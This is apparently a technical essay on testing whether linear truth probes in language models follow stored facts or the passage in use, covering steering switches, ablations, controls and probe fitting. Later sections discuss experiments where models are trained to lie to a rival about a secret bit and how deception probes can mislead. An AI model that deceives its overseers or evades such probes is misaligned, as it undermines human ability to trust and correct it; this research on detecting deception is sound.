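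Hoang and colleagues distinguish value-like features, which are tied to particular information such as Paris, from pointer-like features, which are tied to an operation such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, whatever the word is. A good switch needs pointer-like features, because adding a "Paris" feature in the France item would simply insert the answer. SpARE's selection probably favours pointer-like features, since its items have many different answers and a feature for one city would rarely be active. But Zhao and colleagues list the selected features by number without interpreting them.

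In Gemma-2-2B, Hoang and colleagues looked for sparse-autoencoder features that were active on at least 90% of examples in tasks such as copying from the prompt. They found between 4 and 78 per task, depending on the autoencoder, and none of them were among the thousands of features selected for facts about which country a city is in. Removing nine of the task features cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4% on a task of matching words to labels given in the prompt, a much larger drop than from removing other features that were about as active.

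They then removed one feature at a time in many prompts and recorded the change in the logits. Few features had the same effect in every prompt. Value-like features tended to move the logits in a handful of directions, while the effects of most pointer-like features varied more widely. This is expected, because a feature that helps to copy "London" in one prompt will help to copy "Rome" in another.

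Even a switch made of the right kind of feature can therefore have side effects on a truth probe's scores that differ between statements. Suppose the passage feature from the earlier example has an activation of 3.0 at the end of the London statement, which repeats a word from the passage, and 0.5 at the end of the Paris statement. With α = 2, SpARE subtracts 4.0 from the first and 1.0 from the second. If each unit of the feature adds 0.2 to the truth score, the London statement's score falls by 0.8 and the Paris statement's by 0.2. The truth margin in memory mode then rises by 0.6, even if the truth direction doesn't track the source in use.

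Minder and colleagues avoid this problem at the layer they edit by using a fixed setting along u. SpARE can't simply copy this, because making the same edit to every item had almost no effect.

### Familiar facts and confident answers

SpARE compares items where the model followed memory with different items where it followed the passage. The two groups may differ in other ways, such as how familiar the fact is or how confident the model is in its answer, and mutual information can't separate these differences from the choice of source.

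Suppose there are 100 conflict items, half about well-known facts and half about obscure ones. The model answers from memory on 40 of the well-known facts and 10 of the obscure ones, and follows the passage on the rest. A feature that measures familiarity, and so is equally active on every well-known fact and inactive on every obscure one, has a mutual information of 0.28 bits with the source, out of a possible 1 bit. It could easily rank near the top, but it can't predict which facts within either group the model will answer from memory.

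This is a realistic worry. In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 models a false sentence followed by a question. The 8-billion-parameter model answered from memory on 99% of questions about capitals, but mostly followed the false sentence on questions about Olympic gold medallists. A researcher who sorted a mixture of these questions by the source the model followed would get one group mainly about capitals and another mainly about athletes. The balance varies a lot between models, as the newer ones that Jeripity Venkata tested almost always followed such a sentence.

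Steering with familiarity or confidence features could change the answer by making the model more or less sure of Paris. A truth direction that tracked how strongly the model recalls a fact would then give a positive margin shift even if it didn't track which source the model was using. One precaution is to calculate mutual information separately within groups of equally familiar facts. A better one is to run every item under both instructions, as Minder and colleagues did, so that the same facts appear in both groups. The selected features then couldn't represent familiarity, though they might represent the instruction.

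Bae and colleagues also tried to switch the source when models write code. Their prompts claimed, for example, that Python had removed a function the model would normally use, and they checked whether the model used it anyway. They steered with a single direction from a linear probe, not SAE features. An item was eligible only if the model wasn't already following the target source. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a direction fitted on questions about capitals and Olympic winners switched the model to memory on 25.0% of eligible coding items and to the prompt on 9.2%, or 12.6% overall.

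Switching to memory was easier here than switching to the passage, the reverse of what Zhao and colleagues found. Bae and colleagues suggest that models have seen so much Python that their knowledge of it is easy to strengthen. But success rates on eligible items can be based on very few cases. On questions about capitals, the same model switched to memory on 20.0% of eligible items and to the passage on 1.0%, with an overall rate of 2.0%. With 100 prompts in each experiment, those figures imply that only about five items were eligible for the switch to memory and that one of them switched.

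### Items that do not switch

The margin shift measures the effect of changing the source only on items that switch both ways. For Llama3-8B on NQSwap, SpARE produced the memory answer on 47.51% of items and the passage answer on 77.69%. If both figures cover the same items, between 25% and 48% switched both ways. For Gemma2-9B, the range is 18% to 44%. The direction Minder and colleagues found switched 83% of items.

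NQSwap is probably a harder test. The score requires an exact match, and even without steering, about 31% of Llama3-8B's answers matched neither source. Some failures may also involve facts the model never stored. Zhao and colleagues report checking that the model could answer the questions in their worked examples from memory, but they don't report checking this for the test questions.

The researcher has to decide whether to include the items that didn't switch. Including them dilutes the result. If the shift is 3.0 on the half that switched and zero on the rest, the average is 1.5. But dropping them can produce an apparent shift when there is no real one.

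For example, suppose a truth direction tracks only how strongly the model recalls Paris and similar facts. Steering towards the passage disturbs recall at random, strengthening it by 1.0 on half the items and weakening it by 1.0 on the other half, while steering towards memory has no effect on it. The model switches to the passage answer only where recall has weakened. The average margin shift over all items is zero, which is correct for a direction that doesn't track the source in use. Among the items that switched, the average is 1.0, because the researcher has selected only the items where the disturbance lowered the truth margin.

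If steering affects the margin only by changing the source, we can correct for the items that didn't switch by dividing the average over all items by the share that switched. This gives 1.5 / 0.5 = 3.0 in the first example and 0 / 0.5 = 0 in the second. But the correction fails if steering also has a side effect that is the same on every item. For example, if the margin doesn't depend on the source, half the items switch, and the side effect adds 1.0 to every margin, the correction gives 1.0 / 0.5 = 2.0 instead of 0.

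The items that didn't switch can reveal this error. They received the same kind of edit but didn't change source, so a shift of 1.0 among them suggests a side effect of the edit. The comparison is imperfect, because these items may involve better-known facts or weaker edits. A researcher should report the share of items that switched both ways, and the average margin shift for all items, for those that switched and for those that didn't. The researcher should also report the share separately for familiar and obscure facts, since a switch that works mainly on obscure facts tests the truth probe mainly on what the model remembers least.

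## Where to place the switch and the probe, and which controls to run

Even if a switch works on every item, the layout of the test can determine the result in advance. Some layouts give a margin shift of zero for every possible truth direction, and others give a positive shift for a direction that doesn't track the source in use.

### Layers and tokens that the switch cannot reach

Information in a transformer moves only from earlier layers to later ones and from earlier tokens to later ones. Editing one token's residual stream after layer 16 changes that token's stream from layer 16 onwards and the streams of later tokens from layer 17 onwards. As long as the text stays the same, nothing else changes.

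This is a practical problem because researchers often read truth probes in the middle layers. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, read theirs at layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was close to the best of the ten depths they tried. Minder and colleagues set their direction u at layer 16 of the same model. A test that combined the two would give a margin shift of exactly zero, even for a direction that tracked the source in use perfectly. Removing late attention heads would also give a shift of zero for any probe that reads below them.

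So the switch has to come before the probe, and there is some evidence that this order works well. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) found that in multimodal models, steering usually worked best in earlier layers than probing did, although it peaked late in one model, MiniCPM. But that comparison was between steering and probing the same concept. Here the switch changes whether the model uses memory or the passage, while the probe reads truth, so a researcher has to find good layers for each separately.

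Reading far above the switch is also risky, because the effect of an edit can fade within a few layers. *Stories in Space* (2026) steered a model at a single layer towards concepts such as happiness while the model read stories. Probes detected the change at that layer, but it disappeared within a few layers and the model's behaviour didn't change. The effect of steering a range of eight layers lasted to the output. The margin shift is therefore worth computing at every layer above the switch. If it appears just after the edit and then fades, the probe may have read only what was left of the edit.

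### Reading the layer that the switch edits

A probe that reads the edited layer itself can also give a result that was fixed in advance. Let h₁ and h₂ be the residual streams for the Paris and London statements, at the token and layer where the switch acts but before the edit. If the switch adds the same vector v to both, the truth margin becomes

θ·(h₁ + v) − θ·(h₂ + v) = θ·(h₁ − h₂)

Both scores change by θ·v, so the margin between them stays the same. Using one vector for memory mode and another for passage mode therefore gives the same margin in both modes, so the shift is zero.

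The switch of Minder and colleagues sets the component along u to a value c. Each stream h becomes

h − (u·h)u + cu

and its score becomes

θ·h − (θ·u)(u·h) + c(θ·u)

The last term is the same for both statements, so it cancels when we subtract the scores:

margin = θ·(h₁ − h₂) − (θ·u)(u·(h₁ − h₂))

The margin doesn't contain c, so it is the same at c = −6 and c = 6, and the shift is again zero. The margin can still differ from its value without the switch, because setting the component removes any difference between the statements along u. For example, if θ·(h₁ − h₂) = 0.8, θ·u = 0.5 and u·(h₁ − h₂) = 0.4, the margin is 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 in both modes. Every score is 6 points higher in passage mode, however, and a researcher who looked only at the London statement might mistake that increase for a large effect.

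The value of c can affect the margin only in later layers. Attention heads and feed-forward blocks don't respond in proportion to a change, so their response can differ between the Paris and London statements.

Wang and Gao (2026), in *Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology*, ran an experiment with a similar layout. They fitted a probe for object positions at layer 12 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images. They then pushed the activations at that layer along an axis designed to move the probe's reading, and read the same probe again. The reading moved in the intended direction in 54 of 60 trials, compared with 29 of 60 when they pushed along a control direction that the probe could not detect.

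Wang and Gao regard this as strong evidence that the model uses the axis. But they chose one direction because it moves the probe and the other because it doesn't, so the contrast was largely guaranteed. At the largest pushes, the reading moved by only about a third of the intended amount, so the layer's own computation may have altered the edit. Even so, the experiment measured the probe's reading, not the model's answers.

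### Edits that depend on the statement

The cancellation fails if the edit depends on the activations it changes. Writing d(h) for the vector that the switch adds to h, the margin in the edited layer is

θ·(h₁ − h₂) + θ·(d(h₁) − d(h₂))

The second term is zero only if the two edits affect the score equally. SpARE's edits may affect it unequally, because they remove more of a feature where it is more active.

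Steering along a fixed direction can have the same problem. Sadeghi and Becker add a‖h‖v, where v is a fixed direction and a is the strength, so the push grows with the stream's norm, ‖h‖. If ‖h₁‖ = 100, ‖h₂‖ = 98, a = 0.1 and θ·v = 0.5, the push raises the margin by 0.1 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Reversing the push for the other mode lowers the margin by 0.1, so the two modes differ by 0.2 before any later layer has responded.

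*RAPTOR* (2026) chooses a separate edit strength for each prompt and layer so that the probe's probability reaches a target, which it did in every run. A truth test that used such an edit would return the score the researcher had chosen. Copying the whole residual stream from a donor run causes a similar problem, because a probe at the edited token and layer gives the donor's score, which belongs to a different prompt.

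Edits that depend on the statement can produce a shift in the edited layer, but the shift is uninformative. A researcher can calculate this shift from the unswitched activations and compare it with the shift in later layers.

All these calculations assume that the switch and the probe use the same vector. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, warns that software can break this assumption without an error message. For Pythia models, the standard list of residual streams gives the stream before each layer, followed by a last entry that has gone through a final rescaling. A researcher who miscounts by one layer could put the probe on the wrong side of the switch.

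### Direct and indirect effects of removing a head

When a researcher removes a head below the probe, the probe loses whatever the head wrote along the truth direction. Suppose the probe reads layer 30 and the head is in layer 27. The stream at layer 30 is a sum that includes the head's output r, so zeroing the head changes the score by

−θ·r

even if no other component responds. This is the direct effect on the probe. For the truth margin, it is −θ·(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the head's outputs at the end of the Paris and London statements. If r adds 0.2 to the score for Paris and 0.9 to the score for London, removing the head raises the margin by 0.7.

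Layers 28 to 30 also respond to the head's absence, which is the indirect effect:

indirect effect = total change in the margin − direct effect

If the direct effect is 0.7 but the margin rises by only 0.3 in total, the indirect effect is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so the later layers have cancelled more than half of the direct effect. When a researcher removes several heads, the direct effect is the sum of their contributions, calculated from their outputs in the unswitched run.

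Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) applies the same subtraction to a model's output. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have restored about 0.3. In a 32-layer model, *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that compensation was generally incomplete after layer 13, and that removing components in very late layers had almost no indirect effect. Neither paper measured a truth probe, but if a probe reads just after a group of late heads, most of the change in its score will probably be direct.

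If the switch only deleted information about London and the rest of the model did not change, we would expect the shift to be entirely direct. An indirect effect is more interesting, but it can be self-repair rather than a response to the change of source. Researchers should report both the direct and indirect effects, because two large effects can cancel and leave a total near zero.

### Which token to switch

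Published switches mostly act on the last token of a question, just before the model answers, although *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) also compares interventions at a fact's subject and object tokens. Truth probes usually read the end of a complete statement. If the statement comes before the question in the prompt, a switch at the end of the question can't affect what the probe reads.

Putting the statement last solves that problem. For the France item, the text could be "The capital of France is London. What is the capital of France? The capital of France is Paris." The probe reads the final full stop. The switch could act on the question mark, but the model may have gone back to its usual source by the final full stop.

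A better place for the switch is the last "is", where the model is about to name the capital. The log-probability gap there, log p(Paris) − log p(London), shows whether the switch worked. It should be positive in memory mode and negative in passage mode. The researcher supplies the next word whichever city the model favors, so one run provides both this check and the probe's score.

Making the switch at the last "is" also means that even SpARE makes the same edit for the Paris, London and Rome statements, because they, and therefore the model's activations, are identical up to that point. Removing heads only at "is" leaves the head outputs at the full stop in place, so it can affect a probe there only through attention in later layers.

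A switch made only at "is" may wear off before the full stop. Sadeghi and Becker kept their steering on from the last token of the prompt through the tokens of the answer, and a researcher could likewise steer from "is" to the full stop. This makes a change of source more likely to last, but it also edits the token that the probe reads, which brings back the edit's direct effects on the probe. It makes sense to run both versions. A shift from editing "is" alone is stronger evidence. If there is no shift, the longer edit helps show whether the switch was too brief.

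The researcher can also repeat the question after the statement's full stop to check whether the model is then answering from memory or from the passage. The added question can't change what the probe read earlier. The Rome statement is best for this check because it contains neither Paris nor London, though the model might copy Rome as its answer.

These checks are necessary because a switch can fail when the prompt changes. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) built steering directions from conflict prompts that presented information either as an agent's memory or as direct context. The direction built from memory prompts moved the margin between the two answers by 2.30 on memory prompts, but by 1.02 the wrong way on direct-context prompts. The direction built from direct-context prompts moved the margin by only 0.32 on direct-context prompts. So a switch that works on questions may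 have no effect, or the opposite effect, when the model reads a statement.

### The protocol for the France item

1. Ask for the capital of France without a passage, and keep the item only if the model reliably answers Paris. Write the passage that names London and the three statements.
2. Fit the truth probe and freeze it.
3. Choose the switch, its strength and its layer using other countries. Decide which later layers the probe will read.
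4. Run each statement after the passage and question without the switch. Record the log-probability gap at "is" and the probe's scores at the full stop.
5. Repeat in memory mode and passage mode, which makes nine runs in total.
6. Check that the gap at "is" favours Paris in memory mode and London in passage mode. If it doesn't, mark the item as not switched but keep its scores.
7. Confirm that the probe's scores in layers below the switch are the same in all three conditions. If they differ by more than rounding error, there is a mistake in the code.
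8. Calculate the truth margin in each mode and the margin shift at each later layer. If the switch removes heads at the full stop, separate the direct and indirect effects.
9. Run the controls with the same code, layers and tokens.

If the switch also sets the component along u at the full stop, step 7 can include the edited layer, where the margins in the two modes should be equal. The impossible layouts are useful here because we know exactly what result they should give.

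Steps 2 and 3 come first so that the researcher can't choose a layer or strength because it gives the expected shift. The choice of layer alone can determine the conclusion. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) tested a probe for conflicts between memory and context on biographies with an altered year. The probe had to distinguish claims in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct restored the original year from claims in which it copied the altered one. Its AUROC was 0.53 at layer 22 and 0.98 at layer 28.

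### What the controls exclude

| Control | What to run | What it helps to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Random heads | Remove the same number of other heads from the same layers | An effect of losing any heads at that depth |
| Random directions | Push the activations equally far in random directions | An effect of any disturbance of that size |
| Items without conflict | Use a passage that says the capital is Paris | A shift that appears even when both sources agree |
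| Unrelated facts | After the France passage, compare Tokyo with Oslo as the capital of Japan | A general change in recall or in the truth signal |
| Reversed items | Ask for the capital of the United Kingdom, with a passage that says Paris | A push towards one city whatever its source |
| Graded strength | Repeat the test at several strengths | An effect found only at an extreme setting |
| Fluency | Let the model answer freely with the switch on | A model too damaged to answer normally |
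| Random probes | Score the same runs along random directions | A shift that almost any direction would show |

**Random heads.** In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed heads linked to a model's preference for documents in the language of the question. Removing eight selected heads reduced the preference by an average of 4.8 percentage points. Removing eight random heads reduced it by 1.3 points with zeroed outputs and 2.1 with mean ablation, a sizeable part of a modest effect. For the truth test, the random heads need to come from the same layers as the selected ones, because a head's depth affects how much later layers can compensate for its removal.

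*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) matches its random directions to the real one in layer, token, strength, sign and size. Setting the component of the activation h along u to c moves h by c − u·h. This distance varies between prompts, so a random push should match it prompt by prompt. A second control uses a direction from a probe fitted to shuffled labels, which tests whether the fitting procedure alone could produce the effect.

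Equal distance doesn't guarantee equal disruption. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, so Jiang also uses random directions with a similar variance to the probe's. Sadeghi and Becker instead match the side effect on unrelated text. They compare the model's next-token probabilities with steering (p₁) and without it (p₀), and average

KL(p₀‖p₁) = Σ p₀(t) log [p₀(t) / p₁(t)]

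over neutral sentences, where the sum covers every possible next token t. The result is zero if steering changes nothing. They caution that equal disruption on neutral text need not mean equal disruption on the task.

**Items without conflict.** If the passage also says Paris, both sources support the same answer, and a clean switch should leave the margin between Paris and London unchanged. But a switch may weaken memory's contribution from a to a′ in passage mode, and the passage's contribution from b to b′ in memory mode. In the additive model, the two kinds of item then give

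conflict: shift = 2g + (a − a′) + (b − b′)

no conflict: shift = (a − a′) − (b − b′)

If the switch weakens both sources equally, the second shift is zero, so a second shift of zero doesn't rule out deletion. A nonzero second shift limits how large g can be, because both losses are zero or more and their sum is therefore at least as large as the difference between them. With a shift of 3.0 on the conflict item and 1.0 on the item without conflict, 2g is at most 2.0, so g is at most 1.0.

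**Unrelated facts.** The passage about France doesn't mention Japan, so the model should answer Tokyo from memory in both modes. If it does, the margin between Tokyo and Oslo should stay the same. A smaller margin in passage mode suggests that the switch weakens recall in general or changes how the model represents truth.

Fitting a new probe on the switched runs can help show whether the switch moved the truth signal or erased it. When Jiang removed a probe's direction from small models, a new probe recovered almost all the original accuracy, because the information was also present in other directions. If a new probe restores the Tokyo margin, the switch has probably moved the signal.

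Averaging each item with a reversed one helps to cancel a switch's bias towards a particular answer. For example, a switch might push towards Paris in memory mode whatever the question. This would raise the margin shift on the France item and lower it on the reversed item about the United Kingdom, where the passage gives Paris as the answer. Jayabahu found a bias of this kind when steering a model that reported a secret bit. With the direction fitted on conversations with the ally, the push that made the model more truthful when the bit was 1 made it less truthful when the bit was 0, at every strength that had an effect. Testing only one value of the bit would have made the direction look like a control for honesty.

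The researcher could vary the strength of the switch by trying several values of c between −6 and 6 when using u, or by removing two, four and then eight heads, as Ki and colleagues did. If the truth direction tracks the source in use, the truth margin should change over roughly the same range of strengths as the gap between log p(Paris) and log p(London). If the margin moves steadily while the gap barely changes, that suggests a side effect. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* uses strengths of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, but names 8 in advance as the main setting so that the extra runs don't become a search for the best result.

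**Fluency.** The log-probability gap can have the right sign even if both cities have become very unlikely. The researcher should therefore let the model write a full answer in each mode and count the answers that name neither city or don't make sense. The average KL on neutral text gives a second measure of damage. A switch that fails either check may still move the truth margin, but the result would be weak evidence about a working model.

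**Random probes.** Unlike the other controls, this one keeps the intervention and replaces the truth direction with random directions. In Yen's comparison of restored and copied years, 95% of random directions had AUROCs between 0.09 and 0.91 at layer 28, so a score well above the chance level of 0.5 could still be ordinary. After Yen corrected for testing 21 layers, the truth direction beat the random directions only at layer 28, and that result disappeared when the random directions followed the natural variation of the activations. A margin shift needs the same comparison, on a common scale. The random directions can be scaled so that they separate ordinary true and false statements by as wide a range of scores as the truth direction does, or each shift can be divided by the spread of scores along its own direction.

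## Fitting the truth direction so that the test can tell its readings apart

The protocol starts from a frozen probe, and the statements used to fit that probe can determine the margin shift before anyone switches the model. The test needs fitting data that leave open whether the direction follows the stored fact or the source in use. If the data already determine which one it follows, the test can only confirm the researcher's choice of labels.

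### Two labels that agree on every ally conversation

In Jayabahu's game, a model learns to report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The model answers with a letter, and each prompt has its own code, such as L for 0 and K for 1, so a probe can't find the answer just by detecting which letter the model is about to write.

Each conversation has a true bit and a prescribed answer, which is the answer the game rewards. With an ally, these are always the same. If a researcher uses only ally conversations to fit one probe to the true bit and another to the prescribed answer, the training data are identical, and so are the resulting probes. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. Testing the probe on more ally conversations can't show which label it tracks, because the labels match there too.

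In conversations with a rival, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the true bit. Swapping the labels changes an AUROC of a to 1 − a, so on these conversations any probe's AUROCs for the true bit and the prescribed answer add up to 1. The ally-fitted probe scores 0.006 for the true bit and therefore 0.994 for the prescribed answer.

That score is the average of three training runs, measured at the final layer. The probes fitted on both kinds of conversation, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 in all three runs. The two labels disagree on rival conversations, so these probes can't match both.

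Aliasing doesn't determine which label the ally-fitted probe will follow outside its fitting data. Jayabahu trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same task twice, with different step and batch sizes. Both versions' ally-fitted probes came from conversations in which the two labels were identical. One version lied to rivals every time, and its probe scored 0.056. The other gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and its probe scored 0.815.

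A probe's reading also depends on the layer. In the versions of Gemma and Llama that lied reliably, the ally-fitted probe ranked the true bit perfectly in some middle layers and reversed its ranking in later ones. In one Gemma run, its AUROC was 0.354 at layer 26 and 0.008 at layer 27. A truth direction could also follow the stored fact in the middle layers and the model's answer in later ones. This is another reason to compute the margin shift at every layer above the switch.

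### What the perfect score leaves open

The probes behind the 0.006 and 1.000 results differ in two ways. The second probe's training data included examples in which the labels differ, but it was also larger, with 700 examples against about 350 for the first. Jayabahu didn't compare the probes on equal amounts of training data, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels.

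A more serious limit is that the successful probe may have read a copy of the bit from the prompt. To test this, Jayabahu wrote prompts in which the model has to infer the bit. One gives the lengths of two queues, 74 and 21 items, and the rule that the bit is 1 if the first queue is shorter. Other prompts use the opposite rule, so the model needs both the numbers and the rule. In Gemma-2-9B, the probe fitted on both kinds of conversation stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24. When the prompt stated the bit, a probe could read it by layer 4.

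The delay is good evidence against simple copying. But this version of the model was only instructed to deceive rivals, and it did so in just 54.5% of rival conversations. Three attempts to train a model to lie reliably about an inferred bit failed. Jayabahu therefore has no inferred-bit result for the kind of model that produced 0.006 and 1.000.

There is also little sign that the model uses the direction that recovers the bit so well. Small pushes along it, up to 8.6% of the typical length of the residual stream, produced no ordered change in the answers. Pushes longer than that typical length made at most 2 of 1,000 answers from the reliably deceptive Gemma model truthful. Only the less reliable, instructed version showed the modest response to larger pushes described earlier. Removing the direction didn't change behaviour either, but this is weak evidence, because a new probe could still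 recover the bit perfectly afterwards.

In the game, the reliably deceptive models made almost no mistakes, so the prescribed answer and the answer the model gave were nearly always the same. An ally-fitted probe that reverses its ranking could be tracking either one.

### Which labels coincide for memory and passages

A researcher fitting a truth probe for the France item can use bare facts (statements without a passage), agreeing items (where the passage supports the memory answer) or conflict items. If the researcher labels statements by whether they are true, and the model's memories are correct, the labels line up as follows:

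| Fitting data | Agrees with the truth label | Disagrees with it |
|---|---|---|
| Bare facts | Stored fact, model's answer | Nothing (there is no passage) |
| Agreeing items | Stored fact, passage's claim, model's answer | Nothing |
| Conflict items answered from memory | Stored fact, model's answer | Passage's claim |
| Conflict items answered from the passage | Stored fact | Passage's claim, model's answer |

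When the direction is fitted on bare facts, the stored fact and the model's answer get the same labels, so the fit can't tell them apart. This is useful for the test, though it would be a defect in a lie detector. Because the labels don't favor either one, the direction found depends on how the model represents the two. Switching the model between memory and passage then separates the two labels on new items and shows which one the direction follows.

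On items where the passage agrees with the model's memory, labels based on the passage's claim also match the other aliased labels. A probe fitted on these items might only check whether the statement matches the passage. On the France item, it would then score London above Paris in both modes, even though the model also has a direction that tracks its stored facts.

Recent models nearly always follow a plain contradicting sentence, so most of their conflict items fall in the last row of the table. Labelling Paris as true and London as false in these runs trains the probe to go against the passage, since the labels can be fitted perfectly by a direction that gives a low score to whatever city the passage names. Adding the Rome statement helps because Rome is false but does not appear in the passage. A probe that only marked down the passage's city would score Paris and Rome equally. But the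 model's answer and the passage's claim still coincide in these runs, so the fit cannot separate their effects.

Fitting the probe on bare facts has a practical drawback, because adding a passage rotates the vector between true and false statements, as Adarsh and colleagues found. A reasonable compromise is to put each statement used for fitting after an unrelated passage and question, such as a paragraph about rivers in Japan before a statement about the capital of France. The prompt then has the same layout as in the test, but the passage has no bearing on whether the statement is true. If this probe and the bare-fact probe give similar margin shifts, the result doesn't depend much on the rotation.

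Jayabahu recommends fitting truth probes on both honest and deceptive contexts when labelled examples of deception are available. This makes sense for a monitor, which should recover the truth however the model behaves. But doing the equivalent for the switch test, fitting on memory mode and passage mode together, would spoil the test.

### Why the probe must be frozen first

A small invented example shows the problem. Suppose the activations at the end of a statement contain two numbers, m and u. The first is 1 if memory supports the statement and 0 if it doesn't. The second is the same for the source in use. On bare facts, true statements have (m, u) = (1, 1) and false ones have (0, 0). In the France item, the activations are

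| | Memory mode | Passage mode |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| London | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |

The researcher fits a direction by subtracting the average for one label from the average for the other. These activations give quite different results depending on when the researcher does the fitting and with which labels:

| Fitting procedure | Direction | Margin in memory mode | Margin in passage mode | Margin shift |
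|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit on bare facts, then freeze | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Refit in each mode with truth labels | (1, 1), then (1, −1) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Fit on both modes together with truth labels | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fit on both modes together, labelled by the model's answer | (0, 1) | 1 | −1 | 2 |

The frozen probe shows that the bare-fact direction depends partly on which source the model is using. Refitting the probe in passage mode hides this dependence, because the new direction gives u a negative weight and restores the original margin. Both refitted probes would be perfectly accurate, so a researcher might conclude that the switch doesn't affect the truth direction.

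Fitting on both modes together trains in the invariance that the test is meant to detect. The labels mark Paris as true and London as false whatever the model answers, so the procedure discards u and keeps m. A zero shift along that direction therefore partly results from the labels. The result is still somewhat informative, because a linear probe can find a direction that reads the stored fact in both modes only if one exists. On new items, it would show that the stored fact is still recoverable after the switch, but not that an ordinary truth probe reads that fact.

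Refitting can also produce a difference where a frozen probe shows hardly any. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 versions of an instruction to deceive rivals, without changing the model's weights. A probe fitted on ally conversations from one version and then frozen scored between 0.875 and 1.000 for the true bit in rival conversations from the other 14. Probes refitted on each version's ally conversations scored between 0.080 and 1.000.

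The two probes differed most on one version, where the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. Both had classified every held-out ally conversation correctly, so the usual check on new data of the same kind didn't reveal the problem. Differences in behaviour don't explain the low score well, because the model lied to rivals at almost the same rate under another version (80.3% against 80.5%), where the refitted probe scored 0.998.

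A frozen direction can fail where a new probe would succeed. When Jayabahu took directions fitted on prompts that stated the bit and applied them to prompts that required inference, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282 in one model. New probes fitted on the inference prompts reached 1.000. If a frozen truth probe gives a margin near zero in passage mode, the researcher can also fit a new probe to check whether the stored fact is still readable, but should still measure the margin shift with the frozen probe.

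Anyone refitting the direction needs to split the data carefully. Yen found a problem with splitting a dataset that stores two versions of each question, one with a contradicting passage and one without. If one version is in the training set and the other in the test set, the test example is nearly identical to a training example but has the opposite label. At layer 8, this reduced a conflict probe's test accuracy to 24.4%, well below chance. Keeping both versions together gave 56%. For the France item, all three statements and both modes belong on the same side of the split.

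### Probes for the source in use

A separate probe for which source the model is using helps to show that a truth direction follows that source. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, fitted such a probe on conflict prompts. They first asked the model a question, such as Elvis Presley's country of citizenship, and recorded its answer. They then put a sentence naming a very unlikely alternative, such as Japan, before the question. They labelled a run as using memory if the model repeated its earlier answer and as using the passage if it named the alternative, and they discarded runs with any other answer.

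Their linear probes read the attention and feed-forward activations of four models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. They tested the probes on each of eight groups of relations, such as geography or employment, after training on the other seven. They balanced the two labels, so chance accuracy was 50%. Accuracy was highest, at about 80%, for feed-forward activations in the middle and later layers, at the words in the question that express the relation. At the first token of the prompt, which comes before the contradiction, accuracy was about 50% in most of the models.

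The first-token control is reassuring, but the probes may still have measured how well the model had learned the fact. They could already predict the source to some extent at the false answer in the passage, before the model processed the question.

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, fitted their probes on examples that were each meant to offer the model only one source, to avoid conflicts. To build their dataset, AttriWiki, they took Wikipedia passages and tested whether a model could recall a name without the passage. If it could, they removed the name from the passage so that the model had to use memory; otherwise, they left the name in so that the model had to read it. Each prompt ends with a sentence for the model to complete with the name.

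They report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two sources. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1. In three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, a linear probe on a weighted mix of layers scored between 0.91 and 0.92 at the first token of the answer. Classifiers that saw only the text of the passages scored between 0.65 and 0.67, so wording explains some of the probe's success but probably not most of it.

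Even so, the source the model uses in AttriWiki is confounded with two other properties. Examples answered from memory are always about facts the model knows, and examples answered from the passage always contain the answer. Brink and colleagues tested whether the probe was detecting either of these properties instead. When the model knew the answer and the passage also gave it, the probe classified the source as the passage 87.1% of the time, so it doesn't merely detect known facts. When they inserted the correct answer into an unrelated passage, the linear probe's score dropped to 0.724 and a small neural network's fell almost to chance, at 0.541. The linear probe therefore depends partly on whether the answer appears in the text.

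The results on conflict prompts matter most for the France item, because switching modes changes neither the city in the passage nor the model's knowledge. On prompts like those of Tighidet and colleagues, the AttriWiki probe scored between 0.77 and 0.81, compared with 0.64 to 0.76 for the earlier probe. Fitting without conflicts seems to have produced the better probe, although Brink and colleagues also read a later token and combined several layers. By the first token of the answer, the model may be able to compare the city it has begun to write with the passage.

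The researcher can check the switch by applying a probe of this kind while the model answers the question. The probe should indicate memory in memory mode and the passage in passage mode. If it doesn't, the switch may have changed the answer without putting the model into the state it is normally in when it answers from that source.

However, such a probe labels a whole run, while the truth margin compares two statements within a run. A signal that adds the same amount to both statements' scores cancels out in the margin. The truth direction could therefore lie close to a direction for the source in use and still have a margin shift of zero.

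The test therefore needs a label for each statement rather than one for the whole run. A researcher can collect suitable examples without the switch by giving the model conflict items with written instructions to use memory or the passage, as Minder and colleagues did. The probe should then separate statements that match the model's answer from those that don't. Running each item with both instructions prevents the label from always agreeing with memory or always agreeing with the passage.

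### Probes for the presence of conflict

A truth direction might also respond to disagreement between memory and the passage, whichever one the model follows. Zhao and colleagues, who developed SpARE, found a signal of this conflict in the middle layers of their models. If the signal is the same for every statement about an item, it cancels in the margin, as the signal for the source in use does. If it is stronger for the London statement, it could change the margin in both modes.

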